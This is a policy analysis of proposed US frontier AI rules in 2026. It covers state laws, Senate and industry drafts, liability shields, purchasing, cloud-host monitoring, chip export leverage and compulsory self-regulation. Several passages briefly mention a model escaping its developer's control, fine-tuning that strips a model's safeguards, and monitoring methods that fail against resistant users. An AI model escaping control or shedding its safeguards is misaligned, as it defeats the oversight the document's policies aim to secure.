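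A Senate draft would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes its terms, which come from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. A blocking power would affect a developer that expected to fail a review much more than a reporting duty would. But the negotiators had published no text, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by September 29.

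Anthropic's draft would grant a narrower power, letting the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA reported that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed making CAISI testing compulsory for the most capable models before release. In 2025, it had wanted a voluntary agreement to exempt it from state rules. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that CAISI could not block a release under the new proposal. If CAISI failed to finish a test by the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Every covered developer would be tested, but a careless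 one could ignore the result if it was willing to publish the findings and its response.

| Floor | Whom it covers | Main duties or powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
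| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developers of large models with more than $500 million in revenue | Yearly outside audit | Passed the legislature in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (House) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Risk transparency, outside audits, incident reports | Bill; revised text unpublished |
| Senate draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Duty of care; power to block releases | No published text; talks stalled in September |
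| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | Testing and outside evaluation; a judge could halt a model | Private draft |

#### Whether a federal floor would raise or lower the total

A federal law could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Khan warns that Congress might override state laws before CAISI has the staff and methods to replace them. SB 53 already has penalties, while there is no agreed way to measure some of the dangers in OpenAI's proposal, such as loss of control over a model. Until CAISI was ready, a developer that declined voluntary testing would face less scrutiny than it does today.

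Trahan's revision would reduce this danger by letting stricter state laws stand. But someone would have to decide which laws are stricter, and a court might take years to do so. The technology industry prefers a single standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. This objection is weaker against the frontier laws than against AI rules in general, because the frontier laws' thresholds exempt most small firms.

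States have also struggled to pass minimum requirements without federal approval. Utah's HB 286 used thresholds similar to California's and cleared a House committee without dissent. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House told senators in February 2026 that it was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

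Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for mandatory safety frameworks but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Republicans hold the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). At the start of December, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law.

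### Weaker or conditional relief

A government worried about rewarding careless firms could weaken the legal protection it offers participants instead of making refusal less attractive. Ball accepts that this might reduce participation. Which firms opt out would depend on the program's other terms.

Under weak review, the careful large firm left first when the shield shrank. Under strict review, when staying out costs $50 million a year, the careless firm leaves first. The careful firm would join with no shield, because staying out costs more than the audit. The careless firm joins only if the shield removes more than 75% of its damages, because it needs a large saving to offset the likely bad finding. Reducing the shield from 80% to 70% would therefore drive out the careless firm and cut coverage from 58% to 21%. To keep that firm in with no shield, the government would have to raise the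 cost of staying out above $140 million a year.

A rebuttable presumption also has the advantage that it can be worth more to a careful firm than to a careless one. Suppose claimants seldom overcome the presumption against a careful developer with good records but usually overcome it against a careless one, so that it saves the careful firm 70% of its damages and the careless firm only 20%. Even with weak review and no cost of staying out, the careful firm would then gain 4 by joining and the careless firm would lose 16. A full safe harbor attracted both firms under the same weak review.

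This works only if courts can tell the two firms apart, and Ball proposed the safe harbor partly because he doubts that judges and juries have the expertise. He also cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in tort suits, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A presumption leaves much of that expense in place.

If Ball's shield were capped at $500 million in damage, a developer that expects many small fraud cases would keep nearly all its protection. A developer that mainly fears one enormous disaster would gain little, so the cap would attract companies according to the kind of harm they expect. The cap would not matter to a startup with $5 million, which could never pay $500 million anyway. Ball also notes that courts usually establish the amount of damage during a lawsuit, which a full safe harbor is meant to prevent, so the law would need to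 name some neutral party to estimate the damage beforehand.

ARI rejects all of these shields for developers. Under its plan, passing an examination would create no immunity and no presumption in court. The plan would protect developers that correct their own filing errors in good faith, and it would not penalize a developer merely for a truthful disclosure. These protections make it safer to report a fault without reducing liability for harm. Careless firms might still take advantage of them, as dirty factories did in Mexico's Clean Industry program, but ARI would keep those firms under compulsory examination afterwards.

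### Government buyers

A government can refuse to buy from developers that decline an audit, but this affects only developers that want its business. The careless large firm would join under strict review only if staying out cost it more than $44 million a year. If it made a 20% profit on government contracts, that would mean losing more than $220 million in contracts a year.

Private buyers could add to the pressure. Ball thinks certification could motivate developers more than the threat of a fine, because companies in regulated industries care about a supplier's reputation. The six engineers would feel this pressure, but a foreign developer with no government customers would not, and neither would a company that earns its money from consumers.

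Purchasing rules can also miss open-weight models. A hospital's technical staff can download one without buying anything, so the rule would have to cover what the hospital uses as well as what it buys.

States might still be able to use purchasing rules even if Congress overrode their other AI laws. The FRONTIER Act as introduced leaves state purchasing rules alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A large state could require its suppliers to undergo audits, and a developer might then find it easier to audit all its models than only those it sells to that state.

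Buyers need a test result or certification to ask for, however. CAISI does not pass or fail models, and California's criteria for auditors are not due until 2028. According to Khan, the purchasing requirement in OpenAI's proposal depends on testing methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Officials can also use purchasing power for other purposes, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

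### Cloud and hosting companies

Most developers rent computers from cloud companies, and many customers use models that those companies run for them. Cloud companies can check customers' identities, keep records and cut off service. Some scholars have proposed that governments work through them in this way when developers train large models.

Ansari rates 20 methods for monitoring models already in use, verifying which model is running and how, and enforcing limits on its use. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, but that does not show that the technology would satisfy a regulator. The ratings are largely one person's judgment, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of seven randomly sampled methods.

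The methods work much less well against people who resist them. Ansari concludes that they remain effective when the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. None is adequate against a government that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove a model's internal safeguards, though the host's outside controls may remain.

Hosting companies could therefore affect the six engineers if the engineers rented servers. A host might refuse to run a heavily altered hacking model unless an auditor had examined it. The same rule would cover copies of the open-weight firm's model on commercial clouds, so hosts would do some of the monitoring that the developer cannot. It would not cover copies on private machines, which Ansari treats as outside the scope of the ratings.

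A voluntary arrangement among hosts would have its own selection problem, because careless customers would move to whichever host asked the fewest questions. The rule would therefore have to bind nearly all hosts. It would also be harder to apply than the rules proposed for training. A company that trains a model rents many computers for a long time and is easy to identify, while users send huge numbers of small requests, often automatically. Checking those requests would let hosts see what people ask, which raises privacy concerns that checks on training do not.

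### Access to the market and to chips

A government could require foreign developers to accept testing before they sell a service in its territory. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign developers. In the five-firm example, an American testing requirement might make staying out costly for the foreign firm, which would lose its American sales if it refused.

The threat of losing American sales is weak against a developer that gives its weights away and may have few such sales to lose. Testing its models without its consent would work better.

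The government could also, in principle, attach a testing requirement to export licenses for computer chips. American export rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and on November 16, 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rented restricted chips through data centers abroad, Lau and colleagues report. By May 11 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records, though none had shipped as of May. Chips would probably matter more to Alibaba than legal protection in American courts.

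Congress may move in the other direction. Lau and colleagues describe a revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would permanently bar buyers in China from getting the most advanced chips, even by renting them remotely. A permanent ban would leave nothing to offer developers in exchange for testing. Ball also expects the leverage to fade, because restrictions encourage China to build its own chip industry. A testing requirement would be useful only while Chinese developers still wanted American chips, and only if their government let outsiders examine their work.

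### The case for voluntary oversight

CAISI has been testing models under voluntary agreements since 2024, while Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive law. Companies and officials can also revise a voluntary arrangement more easily than a statute. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises the White House accord, which it calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, for giving both sides room to adapt. For instance, companies can choose auditors without waiting for the government to license any. Compulsory rules can take a long time to become usable. Khan gives the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

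A company can also abandon a promise as quickly as it revises one. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which dropped its safety guarantee for new models because competitors were moving ahead without one. The Cato Institute replies that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks a public commitment. If so, only companies that had made a commitment could be punished, and a developer that doubted it could keep its word would have another reason not to sign. The scheme would then attract careful firms and leave careless ones outside.

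#### Scarce expertise

Few people can evaluate frontier models, and most of them work for the companies that build them. Khan estimates that the June House draft would give CAISI roughly $100 million a year, about ten times its present budget, but still expects it to struggle to match industry pay. A compulsory scheme without enough examiners could be worse than a small voluntary one, especially if models can go ahead when examiners miss a deadline, as in OpenAI's proposal.

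The shortage is a better reason to examine only a few companies than to let companies volunteer. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and thinks government staff could assess them sooner than a new industry of private auditors could. ARI would also start with government staff. Private auditors would take over some of the checking only after officials certified that there were enough capable ones, and the government would always do some examinations itself to keep its staff skilled.

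#### Information

A company may tell a voluntary partner things it would hide from an agency that could fine it. For instance, a developer that expected a penalty might be less willing to hand over a version of its model with the safeguards removed. Mandatory reports can also be thin, as the European Commission found with those it received from OpenAI and Anthropic. Khan notes that, under OpenAI's plan, a developer would write its own report and decide what to leave out to protect security or trade secrets.

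No study has compared what the same company reveals under voluntary and compulsory rules. Voluntary partners can withhold information too, and nobody can penalize them for it. A compulsory scheme can also encourage candor by giving developers less to fear from honesty, whether or not they would have chosen to take part. Khan suggests that developers file a complete version confidentially with the regulator, and ARI proposes punishing knowingly false statements but not bad news.

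#### Overreach

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that officials can take a model off the market without publicly explaining why. People who distrust such power may prefer not to write more of it into law, but officials used it under a voluntary system, through an export law. The Cato Institute, which generally favors the accord, complains that it sets no limits on how the government may punish a company that falls short, and calls this "ripe for abuse".

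A statute could set those limits. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Anthropic's draft would bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from seeking to suspend a model. Opponents can reasonably object that a future Congress might loosen these limits, and that a power nobody has enacted is harder to abuse. This objection has been less persuasive since June 2026, because the government found an existing power and used it.

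#### Compulsory membership

Thomas proposes a compromise in which developers would have to join but would help write the rules. Thomas bases this on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbrokers must join. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves or changes its rules. Minor rule changes take effect immediately, but the commission has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA can fine members or expel them from the business.

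For AI, Thomas would have Congress create a supervising agency and build the private body out of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He wrote in April 2026 that every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it. Member fees would let the private body pay market wages, and staff from the companies' safety teams could sit on its technical committees. This would help it act quickly and with expertise. Because every large rival would face the same rules, a careful company would no longer fall behind by spending more on safety.

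Thomas criticizes Ball's plan on similar grounds. Ball relies on members of a private body fearing that another member's carelessness will lose them their shield, but he also wants small bodies for specialized products. Thomas argues that this peer pressure would be weak in a small body. He thinks each body would need a minimum number of members, which would bring it close to the single compulsory body he favors. He also says of the early version of SB 813 that a voluntary scheme cannot stop the competition that leads developers to spend too little on safety.

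The weakness of Thomas's own plan is that an AI body might have only a dozen members, each with great political influence, while FINRA has more than 3,000. Thomas would add independent directors, whistleblower protection and a supervising agency prepared to intervene. He isn't much worried that large companies would write rules to keep out newcomers, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to build and complying with the rules would add little to that.

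That is probably true of a company training a frontier model from scratch, but it is less true of one that starts with somebody else's open model. If the body's rules applied to such firms, the firms could face costs that their large competitors had helped to set. If the rules didn't apply, six engineers with a modified open model would again be outside the body's oversight, and Congress would have to decide where to draw the line.
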